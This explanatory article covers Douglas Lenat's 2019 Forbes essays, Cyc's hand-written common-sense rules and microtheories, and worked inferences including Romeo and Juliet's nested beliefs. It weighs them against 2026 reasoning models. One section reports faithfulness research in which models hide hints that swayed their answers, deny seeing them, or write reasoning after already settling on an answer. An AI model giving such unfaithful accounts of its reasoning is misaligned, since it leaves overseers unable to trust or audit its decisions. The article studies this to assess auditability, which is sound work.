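# Douglas Lenat's 2019 Forbes essays on what AI does not understand

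## The two essays and the Cyc project behind them

Douglas Lenat (1950–2023) was an American computer scientist who spent most of his career on Cyc, an attempt to write down human common sense in a form that a computer can reason with. In 2019 he published two essays in Forbes, "Not Good As Gold: Today's AI's Are Dangerously Lacking In AU (Artificial Understanding)" and "What AI Can Learn From Romeo & Juliet". He argued that the AI systems popular at the time recognised patterns without understanding anything, that this made them unsafe for serious decisions, and that logical reasoning over hand-written knowledge could supply what they lacked.

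Lenat had made his name at Stanford in the 1970s with AM, the "Automated Mathematician", a program that searched for interesting mathematical ideas. He followed it with Eurisko, a collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb for guessing where to look. Stephen Wolfram recalled in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that some of these heuristics were for making new ones. Lenat began Cyc in 1984, founded the company Cycorp around it ten years later, and ran the company until he died.

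In a 2019 interview with the podcast Voices in AI, Lenat described Cyc as the technology at the centre of the products and services that his company, Cycorp, offered, mostly to very large firms. He therefore had a commercial interest in the remedy he recommended in Forbes. That is no reason to think he was wrong, and he had believed in the approach for decades before there was much of a market for it.

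### What Lenat claimed, and when

"Not Good As Gold" came out earlier in 2019 than the Romeo essay. Cycorp's *Publications* gives only the year. Its *Media & Events*, an undated list that runs roughly from newest to oldest, has the essay directly below a keynote Lenat gave in Chicago on 30 April 2019, which suggests it came out in the first months of the year. The title is a pun on Au, the chemical symbol for gold. In the opening, which Cycorp put on its site, Lenat compared the AI of the day to a person with no working left brain hemisphere. Such a person has trouble with multi-step abstract reasoning, and nobody would let them make split-second decisions about a relative's health or a missile defence system. Lenat thought the world was about to give that kind of authority to programs with much the same impairment. He also promised "a clear path out".

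Lenat's essay *What AI Can Learn From Romeo & Juliet* is dated 3 July 2019 in the reference list of his last paper, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), which he wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Lenat wrote in the essay that people now used "AI" to mean one type of it, neural networks with many layers that learn to recognise patterns from large amounts of data. He likened these to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls "thinking fast", and proposed the name "Artificial Animal Intelligences" because most animals' brains do nothing else. They lacked slow thinking, which involves coming up with alternatives and weighing the arguments for and against each. He used Shakespeare's play as the test. In *The Promise and Limitations of AI*, the slides for his Chicago keynote, Lenat had already noted that a human reader can answer an astronomical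 number of straightforward questions about the play, many of which depend on what a character believes or wants.

In 2019 the systems Lenat had in mind were mostly programs that labelled images, recommended products or matched search queries. Language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, had only just come to public notice with OpenAI's GPT-2. The Next Web (2020) called GPT-2 both a monumental feat of computer science and "pretty stupid". But Lenat's complaint was about learning from data in general, so later, far stronger language models are a fair test of it.

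Little of this was new for Lenat. In *Sometimes the Veneer of Intelligence is Not Enough* (2017), a column published in Cognitive World that May, he described asking Google how tall the President of the United States was when Donald Trump was born. He got 37 million hits and, as far as he could tell, no answer. Google could supply Trump's birth date, the name of the president on that date (Harry Truman) and Truman's height, but Lenat had to put the three together himself. He ended with a list of topics for later columns, including the need for a formal language as expressive as ordinary speech and the prospect of joining "left brain" reasoning to "right brain" pattern recognition. The Forbes essays take up both.

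### Why common sense had to be written down

Cyc grew out of disappointment with the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow field. Lenat told Voices in AI about one that could identify which kind of meningitis a patient had. Given a description of a rusty old car, it would also diagnose the car with meningitis, because nobody had entered the rule that inanimate objects do not catch human diseases. This tendency to fail badly on cases unlike those a system was built for is called brittleness. Lenat concluded that someone had to write out the tens of millions of general principles that every adult takes for granted.

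Lenat was then a professor with six or seven graduate students, and the job looked likely to take a few thousand person-years. Admiral Bob Inman pointed out that at this rate it would take centuries. Inman headed MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, that large American companies had set up to answer Japan's "fifth generation" computing programme. He told Lenat that with ten times the staff, "you'll just barely live to see the end of it", and Lenat moved to Austin.

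The principles can't be collected from books because writers leave them out. In the 2017 column, Lenat gave the sentence "Fred was mad at Sam because he stole his lunch." Every reader takes Sam for the thief. If "because" is changed to "so", the thief is Fred, though the grammar around the pronouns is the same. Readers can tell who stole the lunch because they know things about people, such as that they get angry with someone who steals from them, and the writer relies on them to know this. In a starker example from Lenat and Marcus, a web search for whether people believe that cats can breathe brings up millions of pages on related questions and none on that one, since everybody believes it and knows that everybody else does.

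The argument has a gap, because a fact that nobody states may still be implied in many texts, such as stories of cats that pant, choke or drown, and a program might learn it from those. Wolfram suspected in 2023 that language models could by then generate a great many of the statements that Cycorp's staff had typed in. No such program existed in 1984, so people had to write the statements by hand.

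### How a rule gets into Cyc

Cycorp's ontologists, the people who write the rules, read random pieces of text and looked for places where the author had relied on the reader to clear up an ambiguity. Lenat and Marcus gave the example of a sentence about a horse led into a barn "while its head was still wet". "Its" plainly refers to the horse, but would refer to the barn if "head" were replaced with "roof". From this the ontologist extracts the facts that horses have heads, barns do not, and barns have roofs.

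Next the ontologist makes each piece of knowledge as general as possible while keeping it usually true. "Horses have heads" becomes "animals have heads". The ontologist also adds that an animal has one head, keeps it for life and does not share it with another animal. A software tool helps by moving up the hierarchy of types one level at a time. "Different horses don't share a leg" can be generalised to "different physical objects don't share physical parts", but no further, because different objects often share an owner or a price. The ontologist then writes the result in CycL, the formal logical language in which Cyc's knowledge is stored, and checks it by hand. A second tool flags anything already in Cyc that seems to contradict the new statement.

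Generalising kept the number of rules manageable. Cyc could work out that Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse are different individuals from a rule that no moose is a mouse, but covering the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing this way would take on the order of a hundred million rules. The ontologists instead loaded the Linnaean classification of species and added a single rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other.

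According to Lenat's slides, by April 2019 Cyc held 24.5 million rules, which used 1.5 million general concepts and 42,000 kinds of relation. Building it had taken 35 years, $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, mostly by logicians with doctorates. That comes to about 12,000 rules per person-year and $8 per rule. The pace had hardly changed since the early days. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) had reported about a million hand-written axioms after 100 person-years, or 10,000 per person-year.

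These totals should be treated with some caution. In the 2017 column, Lenat had put Cyc's contents at 15 million rules and assertions. Adding another 9.5 million at the usual pace would have taken nearly 800 person-years, far more than a staff of about fifty could put in over two years, so the two figures probably count different things. Outsiders could not easily check because Cyc is proprietary, which Marcus, in his obituary of Lenat, called its biggest problem from an academic point of view.

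### Rules with exceptions, and contexts

Almost all of Cyc's rules are default-true, meaning that they usually hold but exceptions can override them. The rule that an animal has one head, for example, fails for Cerberus and for the occasional two-headed calf. Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. Teachers mostly sit at work and gym teachers do not, but a gym teacher with a broken leg may sit all day while it heals.

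As a result, Cyc can often build arguments both for and against the same answer, so it needs rules for choosing between them, such as favoring a more specific argument over a more general one. Lenat and Marcus give the example of Fred, who lives in Vitoria, in the Basque Country. Most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, which suggests that Fred does too. But Lenat and Marcus also assume that most people in Vitoria speak mainly Basque. This supports a more specific argument that Fred speaks Basque, so Cyc chooses that one.

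Cyc avoids other conflicts by dividing its knowledge into microtheories, contexts within which a set of statements holds. A microtheory can be a year, a place, a culture, a work of fiction or a person's beliefs. If asked to name a Jedi, Cyc can give several names in the Star Wars microtheory and none in the real-world one, without contradiction. Microtheories also make rules shorter, since a rule filed under 2023 need not begin with "in the year 2023". Cyc had about 10,000 named microtheories by the time of the 2023 paper. CycL can also make statements about microtheories themselves, so there are rules for when a conclusion may pass from one context to another. The microtheories that hold a person's beliefs matter most for the Romeo and Juliet example.

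### One inference, step by step

Lenat's 2019 slides used the example of deciding whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The task was to match the query "someone smiling" to a photograph by its caption. Lenat and Marcus worked out the example more fully in 2023.

The situation has to go into logic first. Call the person *p*, the daughter *d* and the event *e*. Then *d* is *p*'s daughter, *e* is an event of walking that *d* performs, *p* sees *e*, and there is no earlier event in which *d* walks. The question is whether *p* is smiling during *e*. Nothing in the situation mentions smiles, happiness or love, so six rules of common sense have to bridge the gap:

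- **A1.** People love their children.
- **A2.** It makes you happy to find out that someone you love has achieved something significant.
- **A3.** You smile when something makes you happy.
- **A4.** A person's first step is a significant achievement.
- **A5.** If you see an event, you know what was done and who did it.
- **A6.** A person's daughter is one of their children.

On the slides Lenat gave A1 in CycL. Without the two "for all" signs at the front it reads:

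`(implies (and (isa ?P Person) (children ?P ?C)) (loves ?P ?C))`

That is, if P is a person and C is a child of P, then P loves C.

The program now assumes the opposite of what it is trying to show, namely that *p* is not smiling during *e*, and looks for a contradiction. At each step it takes two statements that fit together and draws a new one from them. Lenat and Marcus spelled out the first two steps and summarised the rest. A natural way to fill them in is this:

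1. A6 and A1 together give: people love their daughters.
2. Since *d* is *p*'s daughter, *p* loves *d*.
3. Since *d* has never walked before, *e* is her first step, and by A4 it is a significant achievement.
4. Since *p* sees *e*, *p* knows by A5 that *d* has done it.
5. By A2, *p* is happy.
6. By A3, *p* is smiling.

But the program had assumed that *p* is not smiling. The two cannot both be true, and since the situation and the six rules are taken as given, the assumption must be false. So *p* is smiling, and the chain of steps also explains why.

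Even this small case needs more than the six rules. Step 3 relies on the idea that the first time someone walks includes their first step, and step 6 on the idea that the smile comes during the event, not an hour afterwards. The slides had only four rules. Lenat and Marcus added A5 and A6, which are so obvious that hardly anyone would think to mention them, and that is why the work took so long.

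The result is a strong argument but not a proof. Each step follows logically from the ones before it, but the rules hold only by default. Some parents do not love their children, and a loving parent may be in tears, or lunging to catch a child toddling towards the stairs. Lenat and Marcus still considered the smile extremely likely, which seems fair over six steps. On his slides, Lenat listed as one of logic's strengths that proofs 10,000 steps long are still valid, which is true when the premises are certain. But if each of a hundred steps holds 99 times in 100, independently of the others, the whole chain holds only about 37 times in 100. Cyc often produces arguments of that length, and Lenat and Marcus conceded that long chains can end in error. When one does, a person can read back through the steps, find the rule that failed and add the missing exception.

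## Artificial understanding and the argument that its absence is dangerous

Lenat explained artificial understanding mainly by contrast with things that resemble it, such as a knowledge graph, a store of facts in which each fact links two things by one relation. In a caption to the opening of "Not Good As Gold", Lenat called knowledge graphs beautiful but added that knowing how x relates to y "is a far cry from understanding x and y". In 2023 Lenat and Marcus wrote that understanding is hard to define concisely but consists mostly of knowledge, reasoning and world models (working pictures of how things behave). On these accounts, artificial understanding is the ability to combine general knowledge of the world over several steps, reach conclusions that nobody has stated, and explain them.

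Lenat argued that understanding takes more than a large stock of facts. In his Cognitive World column he compared the 70 billion facts behind Google's search bar with the far fewer statements in Cyc, most of which were general, such as "If you own something, you own all its parts." He argued that 70 billion facts answer 70 billion questions, whereas general rules combine with one another and so answer vastly more. Fluent talk is not enough either, and his April 2019 slides used the example of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. When a patient typed that their dog's mother had died recently, ELIZA matched only the word "mother" and asked to hear more about the patient's own mother.

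Lenat illustrated what he wanted instead with two sentences about a stolen lunch. In "Fred was mad at Sam because he stole his lunch", the theft causes the anger, so Sam is the thief. If "so" replaces "because", the anger causes the theft, and since angry people sometimes retaliate, Fred is the thief. A grammatical rule that "he" refers to the nearest name would make Sam the thief both times.

In the column, Lenat listed what a reader of the "because" sentence can work out besides who the thief is. Fred probably didn't know about the theft until he went to fetch his lunch. Sam may have been hungry or wanted revenge, or he may have picked up the wrong bag, in which case there was no theft. If the next sentence is "Their teacher just sighed", the reader also gathers that the two are at school and have done this before. Working out the pronouns is now a weak test on its own, because Lenat put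 the sentences on the web in 2017 and a language model may have learned the answer from there. The further questions are harder to memorise because there is no limit to how many can be asked.

### The argument and its premises

Lenat's case for danger, and for his remedy, rests on four premises:

1. Today's AI does only fast pattern recognition.
2. Sound decisions in unfamiliar cases need multi-step reasoning about causes.
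3. People are giving systems without such reasoning authority over health, savings, cars and missile defence.
4. Pairing these systems with explicit knowledge and logic would fix the problem.

Lenat diagnoses the problem and promises a remedy in the opening of "Not Good As Gold". The details of the remedy come from his column, his slides and the 2023 paper. A reader can accept the diagnosis and still doubt that Cyc is the remedy.

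Lenat gave the least support to the claim about authority. He named no system in the opening that held "real-time decision-making authority" over anybody's health or savings, and a program that points out a possible tumour to a radiologist does not have it. Lenat and Marcus had better examples by 2023. Lawyers had been sanctioned for citing six court cases that ChatGPT had made up and they had not checked. A doctor who asked ChatGPT for the source of a medical claim did check, and found that the article it cited did not exist, although the journal and the researchers named were real. No machine was in charge in either case, but people can do harm by trusting a program's advice as well as by handing it the decision. The premise has also become more plausible since then. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) listed medical diagnosis and legal reasoning among the settings where language models were already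 in use.

### Left brain, right brain, fast and slow

In the opening of the Romeo essay, Lenat assigned fast pattern recognition to the right hemisphere of the brain and slow, logical, causal thinking to the left. This picture is popular but inaccurate. In most people the left hemisphere handles most of speech production and grammar, but reasoning draws on both hemispheres. Adults who lose the use of the left hemisphere usually have severe trouble speaking, but some people with extensive damage there can still do arithmetic and work out causes. Comparing AI to the right hemisphere therefore fits language models especially badly, since they are best at fluent language, though it suited the image-labelling programs of 2019 better.

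Kahneman's distinction does not match the hemispheres either. He presented fast and slow thinking as convenient fictions, and wrote that neither is located in any one part of the brain. His fast thinking also covers more than Lenat's pattern recognition, since it includes understanding simple sentences and jumping to conclusions about causes. Most readers solve the stolen-lunch sentences this way. Lenat partly conceded this in his column, writing that short chains of reasoning can run so quickly that people are not aware of them. If so, speed does not separate recognising from reasoning, and the first premise must be judged by what AI systems can do.

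### What reasoning models have done since

The main change since 2019 is the reasoning model, a language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Such models have solved problems that clearly need long arguments.

One of these is the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space, and an invariant subspace is a smaller flat piece of the space that the operator maps into itself. Every linear operator on a complex space of finite dimension greater than one has an invariant subspace. For decades mathematicians did not know whether the same holds for every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), two specialists, Eva Gallardo and Carl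 Cowen, announced in 2013 that it does, but withdrew their paper after a gap turned up in the argument.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, which proves that there is a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. An internal research model had found the proof on 14 November. It built an operator as the limit of operators that extend simpler ones on larger and larger finite spaces, then assumed that an invariant subspace existed and derived a contradiction. Cyc also used proof by contradiction in the example of the smiling parent. The model had read a recent OpenAI construction for an easier problem and changed how its blocks fit together. Go Check Yourself (2026) reran a version of the proof written in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and reported in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the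 invariant subspace problem* that three separate checking programs accepted it.

Another success came in July 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). If a system can chain many fast steps together, write them down and build on them, it does what Lenat thought was missing, even if each step could still be described as pattern recognition. The first premise is therefore false as a description of AI in 2026.

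A weaker version of the argument still holds. Mathematics has explicit rules, and a model can check whether a proof works, but Lenat worried about situations where the rules are hidden and the consequences uncertain. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the computer scientist Keyon Vafa gave an example of a model that answers well despite having an inaccurate picture of the world. Vafa and colleagues trained a model on street directions in Manhattan until its routes were right 99 per cent of the time. When they reconstructed the map implied by those routes, it contained invented roads, leaps across Central Park and diagonals through the grid. This was a special-purpose model, so the result shows that the failure is possible, not that the best current models have it.

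*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models more directly. It used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations trade, form alliances and fight, because the game records everything, including facts hidden from the players. The models had to forecast how a game would go, infer hidden facts such as how aggressive each civilisation was, and predict the effect of a change, such as a different amount of money in a treasury. For the last task, the researchers continued a saved game both with and without the change.

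The models were much better at forecasting than at the other two tasks. GLM-5.3 had the best forecasts of quantities such as a civilisation's economy and military strength, yet it ranked the civilisations' traits no better than chance. Most models could tell better than chance whether a change would push a quantity up or down. But in the main setting, all eleven models misjudged the size of the effects so badly that they would have scored higher by predicting no effect. Many reacted as strongly to irrelevant changes as to real ones. Li and colleagues concluded that current models are "competent trend extrapolators but weak causal simulators of multi-agent worlds", which is close to Lenat's complaint. However, the study did not test Claude Fable 5, and it ran the two strongest models overall, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at medium effort.

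On the other side, *From Word to World* (2025) found that language models can predict, turn by turn, how a text-based environment will respond to an action, well enough to help train other programs. The predictions were more or less robust depending on the complexity of the environment and how well the training had covered the relevant behaviour. Language models are therefore still brittle, though less so than the programs Lenat had in mind.

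### Whether reasoning protects against unfamiliar cases

Lenat's slides contain a good example of why an unfamiliar case may call for reasoning about causes. A student solving 11x − 34 = 10 gets as far as 11x = 44 and then answers 213 instead of 4. MathCraft, a teaching program built on Cyc, worked out that the student had subtracted 11 from 44 instead of dividing by it, and had also borrowed unnecessarily. Borrowing turns the 44 into 3 tens and 14 units. Subtracting 1 from each leaves 2 and 13, which the student wrote side by side. A program that learns from past errors may have no example of these two mistakes together, but one that represents the cause of each can combine them.

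But reasoning from rules doesn't help when no rule covers the case. Lenat wrote on the same slides that both types of AI suffer from a "brittleness bottleneck". The expert systems of the 1970s were brittle even though they reasoned from explicit rules. The chatbot ALICE was also brittle. When a judge asked it where Sue's nose is when Sue is in her house, it could only reply "Where it belongs." So the second premise is incomplete, because sound decisions in unfamiliar cases need broad knowledge as well as multi-step reasoning.

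Lenat thought that Cyc's size met this need. For a system that picked patients for clinical trials at the Cleveland Clinic, his team had to add about 120,000 rules and facts, and he reported that Cyc already held 99.5 per cent of what it would need. About 95 per cent of the knowledge it used in a typical case had been there before the project. These figures show that Cyc's general knowledge was reusable, but they do not measure brittleness, which would require counting how often the system failed on patients unlike those its builders had considered.

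Some jobs may not need understanding. Stratos Idreos, a computer scientist at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that he expected specialised models to help find cures for rare diseases even if they don't know what a disease is. If the cases resemble the training data and someone has measured the error rate, a pattern recogniser may be the safer choice. Lenat's argument applies where new kinds of case keep appearing and nobody notices that they are new. Driving and missile defence fit that description better than reading routine scans does.

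### Pairing learned systems with logic

Lenat proposed several ways to join the two kinds of AI. Cyc could call on an image recogniser to identify what a picture showed, or it could generate true statements to train a learning system. In the arrangement he developed furthest, the learning system generates hypotheses and Cyc searches for reasons to accept or reject them.

Lenat's main example came from genetics. A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of many people and looks for variants that are more common among those with a given disease. It yields a long list of correlations, many of them accidental, but explains none of them. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic for the US National Library of Medicine, Cyc took such correlations one at a time and searched for a chain of causes that could link the variant to the disease. The chain on Lenat's slides runs from the gene PARD3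 through two proteins to CYP27B1, the gene for an enzyme that makes the active form of vitamin D, and ends at bone mineralisation.

A chain like this yields predictions at its intermediate steps. In Lenat and Marcus's version, a mutation leads in about ten steps to early osteoporosis, and patients who carry it should also have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D. Researchers can check this in the patient data. If the levels are normal, the proposed chain is probably wrong. On his slides, Lenat named the long-running Framingham heart study as a source of such measurements.

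This is a sensible method, but Lenat offered no results. He described the project in his 2017 column, on the 2019 slides and in the 2023 paper, but in these sources he did not say how many chains Cyc proposed, how many predictions anyone checked or how many came true, and he cited no publication on the project. The missing numbers matter because a program with millions of rules may be able to find a plausible explanation for almost any correlation. A fair test would have mixed in random pairs of genes and diseases and counted how often Cyc explained those too.

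Later work in genetics gives a reason for caution. Healio's *Fracture risk genetically correlated to BMD* (2018) reported on a study that used inherited differences between people as a natural experiment. Low bone density raised the risk of fractures, but the researchers found no sign that vitamin D levels had a major effect. The study shows that a link which seems obvious from the biology can matter little, though it does not refute Cyc's chain, which concerned a different outcome and in which vitamin D may be only a by-product. Others have worked on the same problem without hand-written logic and published their results. Inside Precision Medicine described how a team led from the University of Virginia combined genetic correlations with a network of genes active together in bone to infer what several of the disease-linked regions of DNA do.

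Better support for pairing comes from mathematics. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a team of Claude agents wrote out a proof of the theorem in Lean in a little under two weeks, and Lean checked it. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combined ordinary-language reasoning with formal checking because ordinary language is too ambiguous to verify reliably. This is very close to Lenat's scheme, in which a learned system suggests answers and logic checks them. But a checker in mathematics starts from a few fixed axioms, whereas Cyc's rules about people and bodies have exceptions, so Cyc could never give the same guarantee.

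The Freeciv test suggests that explicit knowledge also helps outside mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28 on a scale where 100 stands for complete knowledge of the game's state and rules. When Li and colleagues gave it tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, the score rose to 51. Sol also predicted the effects of changes better when it wrote and ran a small simulation of the game. So Lenat was right that explicit knowledge can make up for some of what a learned system lacks. But the knowledge did not have to be in CycL, and the model wrote the simulation itself.

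### Reasons that a person can check

Even if a learned system decided as well as Cyc, Lenat would have had another reason to prefer Cyc, which records every step of each argument and the source of every fact and rule it used. His slides showed the arguments for and against the Basque group ETA having carried out the 2004 train bombings in Madrid. The arguments for were that ETA had committed 75 per cent of the terrorist attacks in Spain over the previous 30 years and often struck near elections. The arguments against were that ETA usually gave a warning before attacks that would kill many civilians but had not done so this time, and that it had denied responsibility and had never been known to do so falsely. An analyst who reads this can see that the case for ETA's guilt rests mostly on its past record and the case against on the details of this attack, and can dispute a single line without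 rejecting the rest.

A reasoning model writes out steps too, but they may not be the steps that produced the answer. Researchers test this by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In earlier tests that Young cites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young tested twelve openly available models on 498 questions and got rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. By a rough count of key words, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did, so someone reading only the answer would usually miss it. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of scoring the same responses gave results up to 13 percentage points apart.

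Some failures go beyond omission. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models wrote that they saw no hint in a question while their answers depended on it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model may keep writing out reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. It also notes that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) similarly links the role of the written steps to the task's difficulty. This is mildly reassuring, since hard decisions are the ones people most want explained. It is hard to say how the newest models compare because, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI measure faithfulness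 in different ways.

Lenat's point about auditing has therefore held up better than his point about reasoning. Cyc's record consists of the steps that led to its conclusion, whereas a model's chain of thought is at best good evidence of those steps. But a complete record is useful only if people can follow it and judge the premises. In August 2026 Anthropic's Alpöge announced a result about the six-dimensional sphere with a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid described the paper to Quanta Magazine as "so poorly written". A doctor could likewise lose patience with an argument from Cyc that has hundreds of steps in stilted English.

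People can also check an answer without knowing how a system reached it. The proof about invariant subspaces is valid whether or not Claude's notes along the way were faithful, because Lean checked the proof itself. People still had to confirm that the formal statement meant what mathematicians meant by the problem, and Go Check Yourself did so by going through the statement's definitions one by one. There is no equivalent of Lean for a diagnosis or a decision about someone's savings. A doctor can check a model's stated reasons against the patient's records and the medical literature, but cannot tell from the text alone whether something else swayed the answer.

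## What the Romeo and Juliet questions require, and whether Cyc can answer them

The ending of *Romeo and Juliet* depends on what each lover believes about the other, so the play suits Lenat's argument. Romeo and Juliet have married in secret. Juliet's parents, who do not know this, order her to marry Count Paris. Friar Laurence, who performed the wedding, gives Juliet a potion that will make her seem dead for 42 hours. He promises to explain the plan in a letter to Romeo, who is in exile in Mantua. But officials who suspect plague lock the friar carrying the letter in a house, and it never arrives. Romeo's servant Balthasar, who knows nothing of the potion, sees Juliet's family lay her in their vault and rides to tell Romeo that she is dead. Romeo goes to the vault and poisons himself beside her. Juliet wakes, finds him dead and stabs herself.

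### Three levels of question

In his April 2019 slides, Lenat sorted questions about the play by what a program needs to answer them. The easiest need only text processing. A program can pick out the names of characters and places, infer who knew Friar Laurence from which characters appear together, and estimate from the wording how Romeo feels at the start. Lenat also thought a text search could find who wears a mask in Act II. But the masked guests appear in Act I, and a search of Act II for "mask" finds Juliet telling Romeo that "the mask of night is on my face". She means that it is dark, so even this question takes a little understanding.

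The next level needs what Lenat called limited logics. The simplest is propositional logic, which treats each statement as a whole and ignores its internal structure. Knowledge graphs come next, followed by first-order logic, which has "for all" and "there exists" and applies them to things such as people and times. To work out whether a Montague kills a Capulet, for example, a program has to combine the facts that Romeo is a Montague, Tybalt is a Capulet and Romeo kills Tybalt.

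Lenat thought that the third level needed higher-order logic, which in his broad use can also speak about relations and whole statements. His questions at this level include:

- Which of Juliet's statements are lies?
- What are the relationships between Romeo and Balthasar?
- What argument might have dissuaded Romeo from killing himself?
- Which of Shakespeare's plays has Romeo heard of?
- When Juliet drinks the potion, does she believe that Romeo will believe she is alive until she wakes?

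These questions are hard for different reasons. To spot a lie, a program has to compare what Juliet says with what she believes and what she wants her listener to believe. To answer the question about Balthasar, it has to identify the relation itself, which is harder than finding who stands in a given relation. The question about Shakespeare's plays requires it to distinguish the world of the story from the world in which Shakespeare wrote it. Lenat followed every question at this level with "Why?", which matters because a program could guess the right answer to a yes-or-no question.

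### One question in symbols

The last question in the list is about a nested belief, a belief about another person's belief. To write it in symbols, let *t₀* be the moment when Juliet drinks the potion and *t₁* the moment when she expects to wake. Let `alive(x, t)` mean that *x* is alive at time *t*, and `B(x, t, S)` mean that at time *t* person *x* believes statement *S*. The sign ∀ means "for every" and → means "if … then". The question is then whether this is true:

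`B(Juliet, t₀, ∀t (t₀ ≤ t ≤ t₁ → B(Romeo, t, alive(Juliet, t))))`

In words, as she drinks, Juliet believes that at every moment until she wakes Romeo will believe that she is alive.

The answer is yes, but reaching it takes several steps. The friar has told Juliet that he will write to Romeo, and people usually expect letters to arrive. They also usually believe letters from trusted friends. Juliet does not expect anyone else to reach Romeo first, so she expects him to go on thinking she is alive until the letter comes. She is not certain of all this, and just before drinking she worries aloud that the potion may be a real poison and that she may wake before Romeo comes.

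Juliet's belief turns out to be false, because Romeo believes Balthasar. A program therefore has to store her belief, and Romeo's belief that she is dead, without treating either as fact.

A single link in a knowledge graph can hold `married(Romeo, Juliet)` but not this formula, because the second place in `believes(Juliet, …)` must hold a whole statement, which itself contains another belief with its own statement. A programmer could get round this by creating a separate item for each belief and linking it to its holder, its time and its content. Cycorp's *Technology Overview* says that one could probably put even a Shakespearean sonnet into such "three-word sentences", but that the result would be almost impossible to understand. The program would also need a rule that the content of a belief may be false, or it would record Juliet as dead as soon as Romeo believed she was.

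Lenat's slides give another reason to go beyond knowledge graphs. "Every American has a mother" and "every American has a President" look alike in English, but they differ in logic (∃ means "there exists"):

`∀x ∃y (American(x) → mother(x, y))`

`∃y ∀x (American(x) → President(x, y))`

In the first sentence, each American *x* has a mother *y*, who may differ from one American to the next. In the second, one person *y* is President to all of them. A plain list of links can give the mother of each American it includes, but it cannot state the rule that every American has a mother. First-order logic can express both sentences, so the contrast between them supports using first-order logic but not anything beyond it.

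### Whether higher-order logic is necessary

Lenat introduced his list of hard questions by claiming that answering them at a human level "requires higher order logic". Logicians usually reserve that term for logics in which "for all" can range over properties and relations. Cycorp also applies it to any logic that can express what someone believes, aims for or fears. In Cycorp's broader sense, the claim is nearly true by definition, because a nested belief is a statement about a statement.

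In the stricter sense it is doubtful. The computer scientist Jerry Hobbs (2003), in *Discourse and Inference*, argued that first-order logic is enough for representing ordinary language if it treats events, conditions and beliefs as things. His notation gives each of them a name that other statements can use. Written in this style, Juliet's belief becomes four short statements:

- `alive′(E1, JULIET)`: E1 is the condition of Juliet's being alive.
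- `believe′(E2, ROMEO, E1)`: E2 is the condition of Romeo's believing E1.
- `throughout′(E3, E2, I)`: E3 is the condition of E2's lasting through the interval I, from the drinking to the waking.
- `believe(JULIET, E3)`: Juliet believes E3.

Naming a condition does not imply that it holds. A separate predicate, `Rexist`, marks what exists in the real world. In Hobbs's example "John worships Zeus", John and the worshipping exist but Zeus does not. Similarly, Romeo's belief that Juliet is dead can exist without her death.

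This notation lets a program reason with the ordinary rules of first-order logic, with no special machinery for belief, desire or time. But its universe has to contain everything that anybody can mention, including events that never happen. Hobbs called this "ontological promiscuity". He admitted that the notation does not help people avoid hidden contradictions when they write rules for a subject. When he first worked out a subject, he used higher operators freely, then flattened the result. He also listed belief among the key problems that the approach had to solve. Naming Romeo's belief does not enable a program to infer what follows from it, such as that he will no longer expect to hear from his wife. Someone has to write rules for that in either notation.

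So Lenat was right about what a system must be able to express, but there is more than one way to express it.

### How Cyc reasons fast enough

In general, the more a logic can express, the longer a program takes to reason in it. Most builders of reasoning systems therefore settle for a knowledge graph or something similar. Lenat refused to, and Cycorp looked for other ways to make reasoning faster.

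Microtheories, which are separate contexts in Cyc, are part of the answer. One microtheory could hold the facts of the story, in which Juliet is alive in the vault. A second could hold Romeo's beliefs, including that she is dead, and a third could hold what Juliet believes about Romeo's beliefs. Within a microtheory, Cyc can reason about plain statements such as "Juliet is dead" without restating whose belief it is each time.

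Cyc also stores each statement in more than one form. People write it in CycL, which is expressive but slow to reason with, and Cyc keeps further copies in forms that suit particular kinds of problem. Each form has its own small program, called a reasoner. There were 20 reasoners in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. One handles chains such as "Austin is in Texas, which is in the United States" and so on up to the Milky Way. It works out these chains in advance, so Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the galaxy in one step. Others solve quadratic equations or balance chemical ones. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, Cycorp's staff showed its steps to experts, asked how they avoided such laborious reasoning, and often turned the answer into a new reasoner.

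Cyc gives a problem to the most efficient reasoner that can make progress on it, passes whatever remains to the others, and repeats this until it has an answer or runs out of time. According to Lenat's slides, it spends 90 per cent of its time carrying out its current tactic, 9 per cent reconsidering the tactic and 1 per cent reconsidering the overall strategy.

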